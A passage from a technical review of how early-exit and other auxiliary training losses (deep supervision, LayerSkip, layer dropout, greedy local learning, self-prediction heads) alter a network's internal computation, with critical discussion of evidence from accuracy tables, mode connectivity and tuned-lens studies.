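Lee and colleagues, who introduced deep supervision, also described two ways to reduce its influence during training. They subtracted a threshold γ from each hidden layer's loss and set negative results to zero, so that loss contributed no gradient once it fell to γ. They also suggested shrinking the weights of the added losses as training went on. The last part of training could then optimise the final output alone, although by then the early layers had already formed under the added losses.

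GoogLeNet's designers added two auxiliary classifiers to get useful gradients to the lower layers and so speed up training. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) found little sign that the classifiers had this effect. Networks with and without them improved at almost the same rate until late in training, when the network with them ended slightly more accurate. Removing the lower classifier did not reduce final accuracy. The paper argues that the classifiers act as regularisers, which discourage the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

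*Single-Layer Vision Transformers for More Accurate Early Exits with Less Overhead* (Bakhtiarnia, Zhang and Iosifidis, 2021) points out that engineers then discarded these classifiers. The finished network looks like an ordinary one, but its weights keep whatever effect the added losses had, so a researcher who downloads it could easily miss that it was modified.

*Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest early evidence of harm. They added a single classifier at one of six depths in a ResNet, an image network whose layers add to a running signal much as a transformer's do. They trained the network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and gave the added classifier's loss the same weight as the final one's. The final classifier lost up to 7% of its accuracy, and it lost more when the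 added classifier was earlier in the network.

Huang and colleagues suggested that adding an early classifier tunes the early features to that classifier and discards information that later layers need. Their results with a second network, a DenseNet, supported this idea. The added classifier did much less damage in the DenseNet, where every layer also passes its output directly to all later layers, so they can recover information that an intermediate layer has discarded. Huang and colleagues then built MSDNet, a network with such connections, specifically for early exits.

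### Three ways to train the exits

Krzepkowski and colleagues divide training into phases according to which weights can change, and define three regimes.

| Regime | First phase | Second phase | When the exits can change the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Backbone alone | Exits alone, with the backbone frozen | Never |
| Joint | Backbone and exits together, from scratch | None | Throughout |
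| Mixed | Backbone alone | Backbone and exits together | In the second phase |

Disjoint exits are detached heads, so an engineer can add or remove one without changing the rest of the network. Bakhtiarnia and colleagues give this as the practical reason for training exits this way. Joint training was the usual method for multi-exit networks. The mixed regime is the team's own proposal.

The disjoint regime has another advantage for interpretability, because its backbone is an ordinary network that serves as a control. If every input runs to the end, the accuracy is that of the unmodified model. For example, a small vision transformer, ViT-T, trained on CIFAR-100 has a final accuracy of 63.99% under all four exit methods tested.

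### What happens to accuracy

Lowering the confidence needed to stop at an exit lets more inputs leave early, so the team could choose a threshold that used, say, 25% of the full network's computation on average. For ViT-T on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracies were:

| Regime | 25% of compute | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 10.2% | 35.2% | 61.2% | 71.6% |
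| Joint | 36.4% | 61.9% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Mixed | 35.9% | 63.0% | 70.8% | 71.2% |

Letting the exits' gradient reach the backbone more than triples accuracy at the smallest budget. At the largest budget, joint training loses about 3 points, while mixed training loses only 0.4, which is within the variation between runs. The text results are similar. When BERT, a language transformer, sorted posts into 20 newsgroups at 25% of compute, its accuracy was 68.5% with disjoint exits, 84.2% with joint and 85.0% with mixed. At full compute, disjoint exits were the most accurate at 85.7%, compared with 84.4% for joint and 85.3% for mixed.

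The low figures for disjoint exits accurately reflect an ordinary network. With the backbone frozen, an exit measures what the early layers already make available to a small classifier, and in ViT-T that is not much. The joint and mixed exits give far better early predictions, but training them also changes the backbone, so their results apply to a different network.

Part of the gap could arise because the frozen early layers hold the same information in a form that a small exit can't use. An experiment on exit size gives a rough test. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ViT-T with one-layer exits scored 26.4% at a quarter of the compute in the disjoint regime and 44.0% in the mixed regime. Enlarging the exits to two layers of 2,048 units raised the disjoint score to 34.0% and the mixed score only to 44.6%, closing less than half of the gap. A still larger exit might close more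 of it, though it would use more compute, but the result suggests that training changed what the early layers compute and not only how readable it is.

The effect on the final answer is less consistent. These are the accuracies when no input leaves early:

| Model and data | Disjoint (ordinary backbone) | Joint | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T, ImageNet | 71.6% | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B already trained on ImageNet, then CIFAR-100 | 90.0% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
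| BERT, 20 newsgroups | 85.5% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 65.8% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 73.8% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| ViT-T, CIFAR-100 | 64.0% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 75.9% | 76.7% |

Training the backbone along with the exits lowers final accuracy in some rows and raises it considerably in others. Regularisation may explain the gains, since a network trained from scratch on a small data set like CIFAR-100 is more prone to overfitting than one pretrained on ImageNet. ViT-T gains 6 points, which means that at least 6% of the test images get a different answer, so its computation must differ somewhere. The near-equal scores on ImageNet don't prove that the computation there is unchanged.

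Extra training could also explain the mixed regime's gains. On TinyImageNet, the ResNet-50 took about 520 epochs (passes through the data) to converge in the disjoint regime and about 1,170 in the mixed one. The team stopped each phase when accuracy on held-out images no longer improved, so the backbone had apparently finished learning, but restarting training can still improve a finished network. The right control would give the backbone a second phase of ordinary training without exits, but none of the seven regimes the team tried does this.

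Branch-wise training, one of the other regimes, is an extreme test of Huang and colleagues' explanation. It trains and freezes the layers up to the first exit, then those between the first and second exits, and so on. The early layers therefore never receive any gradient from the final loss. ViT-T's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 34.5%, about half that of the ordinary network. Early layers trained only for their own exit are evidently a poor basis for the later ones. Joint training avoids most of this damage because the final loss also trains the early layers.

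### Gradient dominance, rank and mutual information

Accuracy doesn't reveal what happened inside the backbone, so Krzepkowski and colleagues also took four other measurements.

Gradient dominance describes which exits' gradients most influence the shared weights during training. The team found that mixed training favours the deeper exits, and tried to reproduce this effect in joint training by giving deeper exits a larger weight in the loss. On TinyImageNet, this raised the joint model's accuracy at full compute from 65.0% to 66.1%, about halfway to the mixed model's 67.2%, but lowered it by 1.7 points at the smallest budget. The same change added only 0.25 points to the mixed model. These differences are not much larger than the spread between runs, but they fit the idea that joint training does worse because early exits have too much influence on the shared weights. They don't show what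 mechanism the model has after training.

Numerical rank describes the trained network by counting the independent directions in which a layer's activations vary noticeably across many inputs. Reordering or rotating the activations doesn't change the count, so researchers can compare two models without first matching their neurons. In an ordinary network, rank was high in early layers and low in late ones. When training the exits also changed the backbone, rank rose across the layers and became more even. Mixed training made it more even than joint training did, with lower rank in early layers and higher rank in late ones.

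This is good evidence that the representations changed, but rank is a coarse measure of mechanism. In the toy network from the first section, layer 1 outputs x₁ without the exit and x₁ + x₂ with it. Both outputs are single numbers, so both have rank 1, even though the exit has moved the addition of x₂ into that layer. Rank can also change when the mechanism doesn't, for example if a layer carries extra directions that no later layer uses.

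Mutual information, written I(X; Z), measures how much a layer's state Z reveals about the input X. In the toy network, all four inputs are equally common, so knowing x₁ gives 1 bit of information about the input, while knowing x₁ + x₂ gives 1.5 bits. The exit therefore raises I(X; Z) after layer 1 from 1 to 1.5 bits and leaves it at 1.5 bits for the final output. The team's 2025 version describes a similar increase in the early layers of real networks trained with exits, and a decrease in the late layers. They suggest that the late layers need less information about the input because many decisions have already been made, and that joint training therefore suits easy data, where most inputs leave early.

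I put less weight on this measurement than on the others. A trained network is deterministic, so if every image produces a different state, Z identifies X exactly at every layer, and the true mutual information is the same at each one. Any measured difference between layers then comes from how the estimator adds noise to the states or groups similar ones, so it partly reflects how far apart the states lie. The team's 2024 draft also described the effect differently, as a reduction in mutual information compared with a network without exits.

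### Which models share a basin

The result that sounds most like a change of mechanism comes from mode connectivity, which is tested here by mixing the weights A and B of two trained networks. The mixed networks have weights (1 − t)A + tB, with t going from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss along this line minus the average loss of the two original networks. If there is no barrier, the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

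The researcher has to align the networks before mixing them, since two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons can give nonsense when averaged. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents methods for reordering network B's neurons to match network A's as closely as possible.

Krzepkowski and colleagues applied this kind of test to ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. After alignment, the disjoint and mixed models shared a basin, and the joint model was in a different one. This suggests but does not establish that joint training produces a different mechanism and that mixed training preserves the original.

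The starting points may explain the whole pattern. The disjoint backbone is a trained ordinary network, and the mixed backbone is one that has been trained further. Comparing them is close to comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, and fine-tuned models often stay connected to the model they came from. The joint model starts from random weights and receives different gradients from the first step, so it is unsurprising that it ended up in a different place.

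The obvious baseline is a pair of ordinary networks trained with different seeds. The team repeated their accuracy experiments with several seeds but reported no connectivity test between two runs of the same regime. Ainsworth and colleagues had already tested such pairs, using ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10. At standard width, a barrier remained even after alignment, but it shrank as they widened the networks and disappeared in the widest. Barriers are larger on harder data such as CIFAR-100, where *Model Merging* (2026) reports values of about 0.9 to 1.5 between ResNets eight times the standard width. The value depends on the alignment method and on whether the loss is measured on training or test images.

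By this test, two standard ResNet-20 models without exits would probably land in different basins if they were trained from different seeds. The joint model's separate basin is therefore not evidence that the exits had an effect.

A barrier also doesn't prove that no better alignment exists. A network of this kind has an astronomical number of permutations, and Ainsworth and colleagues note that a search may fail to find a good one even if it exists. They also mention symmetries other than reordering, such as moving a feature to another layer, which is relevant here because exits favor computing features earlier.

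### Basins and mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) make a serious argument for the other side in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two networks, even after allowing for symmetries, then the networks use different mechanisms. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a small box to the images whose position revealed the class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while those trained without it used the picture. Curved low-loss paths connected the two kinds of network, but no straight ones did.

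Fine-tuning gave further support. In one experiment, a network was trained on images, 60% of which had a box, and then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without one. Its accuracy was 75.7% on images without a box but only 23.6% on images with the box in a random place, so the box still decided many answers even though the network seemed to have learned to use the picture. In related experiments, fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate generally left the network connected to its starting point and still reliant on the box, while a large learning rate produced a barrier and changed what the network relied on.

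If the conjecture holds, the joint model may well use a different mechanism from the disjoint one. But the conjecture applies equally to two ordinary ResNet-20 models with different seeds, provided no better alignment exists. Either the barrier doesn't imply a different mechanism, or ordinary networks differ in mechanism from run to run. In both cases, the barrier isn't evidence that the exits had any effect beyond that of a new seed.

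Lubana and colleagues also use the word "mechanism" more loosely than an interpretability researcher would. They count two networks as mechanistically similar if their predictions withstand the same changes to the input, such as a moved box or a new background. This definition identifies which parts of the input a network relies on, but not which layers or components process them. It therefore treats the toy network as having the same mechanism with and without its exit, even though the exit moves all the processing into layer 1.

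The toy network also shows that two solutions can differ in this way and still share a basin. Every point on the straight line from the ordinary solution (a₂ = 0, b = 1) to the one with the exit (a₂ = 1, b = 0) satisfies a₂ + b = 1 and has zero final loss, so there is no barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear networks allow this, and they don't claim that connected models must share a mechanism. Real networks aren't linear, but the example shows that the mixed model's basin can't by itself establish that the exits left its mechanism unchanged.

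Another result from Krzepkowski and colleagues, also with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, points away from that conclusion. They plotted how the loss changes as they move a trained network's weights in random directions. In these plots the mixed model resembles the joint one, while the disjoint model differs from both. Some of the disjoint model's early exits aren't even at a minimum of their own loss, because training never adjusted the backbone to suit them. The two results are compatible because the mixed model stayed near its starting point while still adapting its early layers to the exits.

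### A fairer test

Some of the confounds would be easy to remove. Ordinary runs of very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 do connect, so repeating the connectivity test with them would make a barrier between the joint and disjoint models informative. The test could also be run on the ViT-B models, because all three regimes start from the same network pretrained on ImageNet. Joint training still lowered ViT-B's final accuracy by about 2 points. If the joint model also left the basin while the other two stayed, the starting point could not explain the difference.

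None of the four measurements intervenes on a component, so none can show whether corresponding parts play corresponding roles. The mixed regime is unusually well suited to an experiment that could. Researchers could make three versions of one trained backbone: one left frozen, one trained further with exits, and one trained further for just as long without them. Because all three start from the same weights, attention head 7 in one is likely to correspond to head 7 in the others, which avoids much of the matching problem in Kerce's comparison. Ablating each head in all three versions and measuring both direct and total effects would show how much the exits change the heads' roles beyond the changes caused by further training alone.

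## Early exits in large language models

Engineers have also added early exits to language models with billions of parameters. Their goal is to save computation, not to make the models interpretable, but their change to training is similar to Kerce's.

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, first measured how much computation an ordinary model could save by exiting early. They ran Llama1 7B on one coding prompt and applied the logit lens after each of its 32 layers. On average, a token needed 23.45 layers, so even a perfect stopping rule would have saved only about 26% of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a simple loop needed all 32 layers. Another token, "range", was the top prediction by layer 7, lost that place between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. The team then changed the training so that easy tokens would finish sooner.

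### The LayerSkip recipe

LayerSkip combines layer dropout with a loss at every layer. Layer dropout skips whole layers at random during training:

x_next = x + M · f(x)

Here f(x) is everything the layer would add to the residual stream, and M is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The value of p rises from 0 in the first layer to 10% or 20% in the last, which discourages the network from relying on its final layers for essential computation.

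As in Kerce's experiment, the model's own output layer decodes every intermediate state, so the added losses need no new heads. The weights on all the losses, including the final one, add up to 1 and grow roughly with the square of the depth, since predicting is easier in later layers. Each early exit has a small weight, but there are so many that, with the settings for Llama2 7B, the final loss would have only 11% of the total weight if every exit were active at every step.

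Elhoushi and colleagues found that keeping every exit active at every step slows training and lowers the accuracy of the last layer. They tried two schedules to avoid this. The rotating schedule activates every R-th exit and shifts the selection at each step. For Llama2 7B they used R = 8, so about four exits were active at a time. If the final layer's loss is included at every step, it gets roughly half of the total weight under this schedule, compared with 80% in Kerce's small model. The gradual schedule starts with the exits nearest the top and adds lower ones at regular intervals until all are active halfway through training.

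### What happens to the final answer

The team continued training released Llama models with this recipe and tested them at the last and middle layers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and NaturalQuestions requires short written answers.

| Model and test | Last layer, released model | Last layer, LayerSkip | Middle layer, released model | Middle layer, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
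| Llama2 7B, MMLU | 46.0% | 43.1% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| Llama2 13B, MMLU | 55.2% | 53.7% | 49.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama3 8B, MMLU | 66.5% | 60.5% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama2 7B, NaturalQuestions | 25.1% | 23.2% | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama3 8B, NaturalQuestions | 30.3% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 4.6% |

Llama3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell from 54.2% to 45.0%. But its predictions of Wikipedia text improved slightly. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, fell from 5.63 to 5.38 at the last layer.

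These comparisons don't show that the exits caused the lower scores. The LayerSkip versions were trained on a further 52 billion tokens (419 billion for Llama3 8B) from a different mix of data, while the released models had no further training. There was no control Llama model trained further on the same data without exits or dropout. The models trained from scratch do have a matched control, and their last layer scored slightly worse than the control's on some tasks and better on others. But they were trained on only 26 billion tokens, and some of their scores were close to chance.

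*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) reports a clearer drawback in Gemma models converted to apply the same layers repeatedly. Training the intermediate outputs together with the final one significantly degraded the final output, even when the added losses had much smaller weights. The chosen recipe instead trains the exits after the main training.

The largest changes are in the middle of the network. On Wikipedia text, LayerSkip reduced the middle layer's perplexity from 1,900 to 8 in Llama2 7B and from 110,000 to 12 in Llama3 8B. Much of this improvement probably comes from a change in the format of the middle layer's state, so these numbers don't measure how much computation moved to earlier layers. Guessing uniformly over Llama3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, but on computer code the middle layer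 of the released Llama3 8B scored 295,000. A lack of information about the next token can't explain a score worse than uniform guessing, so the output layer must be decoding the state incorrectly.

Ordinary training seems to produce this mismatch gradually. When Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on increasing amounts of text, the last layer's perplexity fell, but the middle layer's rose drastically. The exit loss prevented the rise, and layer dropout reduced it.

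### Layer dropout without exit losses

LayerSkip uses dropout and exit losses together, so it is hard to tell which changes the backbone. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) studied dropout alone in more than 2,400 training runs. Its preferred recipe, like LayerSkip's, drops later layers more often, but it also lowers the dropout rate steadily to zero by the end of training.

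Without dropout, the loss rose sharply when they removed even the last layer. With it, the loss stayed steady as they removed several. The larger models show the size of the effect:

| Model | Highest dropout rate | Loss with all layers | Loss after 75% of the layers | Loss with every other layer skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | None | 1.849 | 3.943 | 4.260 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | 60% | 1.836 | 2.329 | 2.282 |
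| 3.9 billion parameters | None | 1.732 | 3.834 | 6.446 |
| 3.9 billion parameters | 80% | 1.745 | 2.143 | 2.129 |

The two 3.9-billion-parameter models predict text almost equally well, but removing the last 10 of their 40 layers increases the ordinary model's loss by 2.10 and the other's by 0.40. Taken at face value, this means the ordinary model relies on those layers about five times as much.

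As with LayerSkip, part of that difference could be due to format. Elhoushi and colleagues tested this on models of up to 906 million parameters. They froze each backbone, as in the disjoint regime for image classifiers, and trained an extra transformer layer (an adapter) at each exit to match the model's final output. The models trained with dropout still made better early predictions, so their earlier layers probably compute more of the prediction, although a larger adapter might reduce the difference.

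Other results suggest that the training recipe creates this tolerance. When the team applied dropout only to every other layer, the model performed well with middle layers skipped but did no better at early exits. Models whose dropout rate had fallen to zero by the end of training were about as good at early exits as models with constant dropout, with the same training compute. Someone who downloaded such a model would find an ordinary architecture and no sign of how it came to tolerate missing layers.

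This complicates ablation studies in the same way as self-repair, because removing a layer does less damage whether or not the layer contributes when present. If Kerce is right, a loss at every layer has the opposite effect on single attention heads, so removing one does more damage. An ablation study of a LayerSkip model would have to separate these two effects.

### Blocks that learn only from their own exits

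In LayerSkip the final loss still trains every layer. One can go further and let the early layers learn only from their own exits. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, did this to spread training over many weakly connected machines. They cut a transformer into two or four blocks and stopped the gradient at each boundary:

h_k = F_k(sg[h_(k−1)])

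F_k is block k, and sg (stop-gradient) keeps the gradient from passing through. During training, each block before the last predicts the next token with its own head, which the team later discards. The last block uses the model's real output layer.

They compared a small MLP head with a head that has an extra transformer layer. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than with ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

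| Model | Ordinary loss | 2 blocks, MLP head | 4 blocks, MLP head | 2 blocks, transformer head | 4 blocks, transformer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 2.771 | +0.046 | +0.132 | +0.028 | +0.078 |
| 400 million parameters | 2.418 | +0.041 | +0.112 | +0.032 | +0.075 |

The best four-block version of the larger model, in which the first head also predicted the token after next, reduced the gap to 0.062. Moon and colleagues used one seed per configuration, but they estimated the variation between runs at about 0.0025, far below most of these gaps. They did not account for the extra computation that the heads add to local learning.

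The language models got only modestly worse for such a drastic change. A 0.075 increase in loss raises perplexity by about 8%. An image classifier's accuracy fell by almost half when Krzepkowski and colleagues trained it one branch at a time, freezing each branch before training the next. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the language models' blocks kept training together.

In the locally trained models, however, the losses of all four blocks followed nearly the same curve during training. The first block, with 3 of the 12 layers in the smaller model, came close to the loss of the full stack, and the later blocks barely improved on it, which one would not expect of a deep network. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia, meaning that each block learns to predict the next token by itself and does little to prepare useful input for the next block. In ordinary training,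 the gradient from the final loss can lead an early layer to learn a feature that becomes useful only ten layers later, but stopping the gradient prevents this.

The heads compute some of the early prediction themselves, and the finished model no longer has them. In the smaller four-block model, a transformer head uses more computation per token than the three layers it trains.

### Do ordinary models already have exits?

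If ordinary models settled their predictions early without any special training, adding exits might change little. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, devised a score to measure this. For an exit after layer l of L, they combine the share of layers skipped, w_l = (L − l)/L, with s_l, the cosine similarity between the logits at that layer and the final logits, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

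A_l = s_l^α · w_l^(1−α)

The constant α sets the balance between accuracy and speed. The early-exit adaptability score is the average of A_l over all layers except the last.

In most models, similarity to the final layer started low and grew gradually. In Llama3 8B and the Qwen models, it stayed fairly low for most of the network and rose sharply near the end. Wei and colleagues also estimated how much computation an ideal exit rule could save. Their rule is given the final logits in advance and stops at the first layer that is similar enough to the final one, with a threshold that keeps the loss of accuracy within 5 points.

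| Model | Year | Adaptability score | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2023 | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 2024 | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2024 | 0.36 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama4-Scout | 2025 | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

The low skip rates are good evidence that these models do not behave as if they had exits, at least when their own output layer reads the states. The evidence for a decline over time is weaker. The score fell from Llama2 to Llama3, but it rose from 0.36 in Qwen2 to 0.41 in Qwen2.5 and 0.51 in Qwen3. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models tested, has the highest score. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLPs for each token. Wei and colleagues conclude, mainly from comparing two Qwen3 models,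 that this design suits early exits less well than an ordinary transformer.

The score is hard to interpret. If the rescaling maps a similarity of −1 to 0 and of 1 to 1, unrelated logits get s_l = 0.5. A model whose intermediate logits were unrelated to its final logits at every layer would then score between 0.47 and 0.50 for any α. Llama3-8B scores 0.46, about what unrelated logits would give, and Llama2-7B scores only slightly higher, at 0.52. Qwen2-7B scores lower because its similarities were often negative.

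A LayerSkip version of Llama3 8B scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the original, so training with exits does change what the score measures. Ordinary training appears to have the opposite effect. In early checkpoints of Pythia-12B, similarity rose almost linearly with depth, but by the end of training it had a long, low plateau in the middle layers. This is consistent with the rising middle-layer perplexity in the LayerSkip experiments. In both cases, though, the output layer may be unable to decode what the middle layers contain.

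### Reading a frozen model with the tuned lens

The tuned lens addresses that problem without changing the model. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, freeze a finished model and fit a separate translator to each layer, consisting of a matrix A_l and a vector b_l:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The matrix can rotate and rescale the state into the final layer's format, and the vector supplies a constant that later layers would normally add. Training adjusts only the translators, minimising the KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true next token, training doesn't reward the translators for learning facts about text that the model hasn't learned.

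A tuned lens is thus a set of detached exits, so whatever it decodes was already in the model without any exit loss. It decodes much more than the logit lens. On one sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions before layer 21, while the logit lens gave none. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token.

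The choice of lens therefore affects how deep in the network a computation seems to happen. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) applied both lenses to a transformer built from units meant to be easy to interpret, and the computation behind a completion became visible several layers earlier with the tuned lens. The late rise that Wei and colleagues found might also move to earlier layers if measured with a tuned lens. Fitting a separate tuned lens to Llama2 7B and to its LayerSkip version would show how much of the drop in middle-layer perplexity from 1,900 to 8 comes from a change of format.

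A lens could still rely on information that the model does not use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the direction whose removal changed the lens's prediction most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model's own state by setting it to its average value, and ran the later layers. They found that directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found none with a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

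*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also reports a test in Pythia 160M of whether changing the important directions shifts the lens's prediction and the model's prediction in the same way. The tuned lens agreed with the model better than the logit lens did, but both agreed less in early layers. That is a drawback here, because exit training should have its largest effect in those layers.

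### What the lens can miss

The causal check gives the lens only partial support, because even the directions that influenced the lens least had some effect on the model. Barez and colleagues point out that the lens shows what a model is likely to predict, not what it is computing, and that the learned maps may hide intermediate steps by making every layer resemble the final output.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), for example, applied tuned lenses to four ordinary models. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of these early predictions, which the paper describes as statistical guesses by the model. But a lens trained to match the final output will favour common tokens whenever the hidden state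 contains little information about that output, so the guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. The result shows only that the first layer contains little information about the answer.

Their other experiment doesn't depend on the lens. They took the model's state at a given layer while it was judging the sentiment of a sentence, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D after a swap in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in later ones. The change came at about the depth where the lens had shown the valid options reaching the top ranks. In this task at least, the lens tracked something the ordinary model does partway through.

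An intermediate prediction can be more accurate than the final one. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested recent Qwen and Gemma models on sequences from an artificial random process whose correct probabilities are known. Tuned-lens predictions from early-to-middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the models' final outputs were. The lenses were never given the correct probabilities, so the information must have come from the models. One possible explanation is that later layers adjust the prediction towards patterns learned from ordinary text.

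Some of the information a model uses never shows up as a prediction. For example, adding a function vector to the residual stream makes a model carry out a particular task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried to read such vectors with both lenses. In all six models tested, fewer than 6% of the tokens that either lens produced were related to the correct answer. The tuned lens in that study could only rescale and shift each number separately, so a full tuned lens might do better. But if exit losses push out information that later layers need, as Huang and colleagues suggested for image classifiers, a lens trained on predictions could easily miss the change.

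## Extra prediction heads for later tokens and for the model's own activations

Early exits predict the same thing as the model's final output, but from earlier layers. Some researchers instead train heads to predict the network's own hidden activations, and many large language models have heads that predict tokens further ahead in the text. Gradients from both kinds of head normally reach the backbone, so these heads could change it as exits do.

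### Predicting the network's own activations

A head that predicts activations is a kind of self-report, which sounds useful for interpretability. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested what it does to the network. They trained small classifiers whose output layer had to predict both the class of the input and the activations of a chosen hidden layer. The loss was

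L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n) Σ (â_i − a_i)²

L_c is the ordinary classification loss, a_i is the activation of one of the n target neurons, and â_i is the network's prediction of that activation. w_s is the auxiliary weight on self-prediction.

Both â_i and a_i depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the error by improving the prediction or by changing the activation. Suppose there is one activation, a = 2, and the head predicts it as 0.5a. The squared error is 1. Raising the head's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the error to 0.25. Changing the network so that a is halved also cuts the error to 0.25, without any change to the head.

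Premakumar and colleagues expected this to happen on a larger scale. They hypothesized that a network trained to predict itself becomes simpler and therefore easier to predict. If so, an accurate self-report is poor evidence about the original network, because training may have made the report accurate by simplifying the network. A detached head would avoid this problem, since it can only learn to predict the network as it is.

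### Two measures of complexity

The team measured complexity in two ways, after removing the self-prediction outputs so that all the networks had the same structure. One measure was the standard deviation of the weights in the output layer. A narrow distribution can mean many weights are close to zero, so the layer barely uses many of its inputs, but it can also mean all the weights are somewhat smaller and the layer still uses every input.

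The other measure was the local learning coefficient, also known as the real log canonical threshold. It describes how many directions in weight space affect the loss near a trained solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^μ, where μ is the coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, μ is d/2. If some changes to the weights leave the loss the same, μ is smaller.

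The toy network from the first section has three weights, but its final loss depends only on a₁ and the sum a₂ + b, so the coefficient μ is 1 instead of 1.5. It is 1 at both solutions, with and without the exit, even though the exit moves all the computation into layer 1. So μ can stay the same when the mechanism changes, though a change in μ is still evidence that the network changed.

### What self-prediction did

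Premakumar and colleagues compared each self-predicting network with an ordinary one on three tasks, with 10 runs of every version.

| Task | Network | Auxiliary weights | Spread of output weights | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One hidden layer of 64 to 512 neurons | 1 to 50 | Narrower, usually more so at higher auxiliary weights | Lower, and lower still at higher auxiliary weights |
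| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet-18 with an extra hidden layer | 0.5 to 2 | Narrower, with no steady trend | Lower, and lower still at higher auxiliary weights |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | Word embeddings and one hidden layer | 100 and 500 | Narrower, more so at 500 | Lower, more so at 500 |

Accuracy barely changed in most cases and rose slightly on IMDB. However, the two smallest MNIST networks failed to learn the digits at auxiliary weights of 20 and 50, and their coefficients at those weights were meaningless.

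With a matched control and repeated runs, this is stronger evidence that an added head changes a network than Kerce's single pair of models. The explanation is less secure. On MNIST and IMDB, the output layer reads the same hidden layer that it has to predict, so it could solve the task by copying. Leaving out the bias terms, the prediction is â = Wa and the error is

|(W − I)a|²/n

where I is the identity matrix. If W reaches I, the error is zero whatever the hidden layer computes, and the network has no reason to simplify. Until then, the loss acts as a penalty on large activations. The simplification might therefore come from that penalty and have little to do with self-prediction. A control with a plain penalty on activation size would help to separate the two explanations, but the team compared self-prediction only with no added loss.

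The learning coefficient may also be underestimated. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained solution and measuring how much the loss rises on average, which assumes that the solution is a minimum of that loss. The self-predicting networks were trained on two losses but measured on classification alone, so sampling may find nearby weights that classify better, which lowers the estimate. Putting more weight on the self-prediction loss would increase this error and produce the same trend as real simplification. The paper's supplement acknowledges the problem for networks with too much weight on self-prediction. The finding of narrower output weights doesn't depend on this sampling, but it covers only one layer.

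Neither measure directly tests whether the networks became easier to predict. One direct test would be to freeze an ordinary network and a self-predicting one, train new heads on each to predict a hidden layer from an earlier one, and compare the errors after adjusting for activation size.

### Are such networks easier for others to read?

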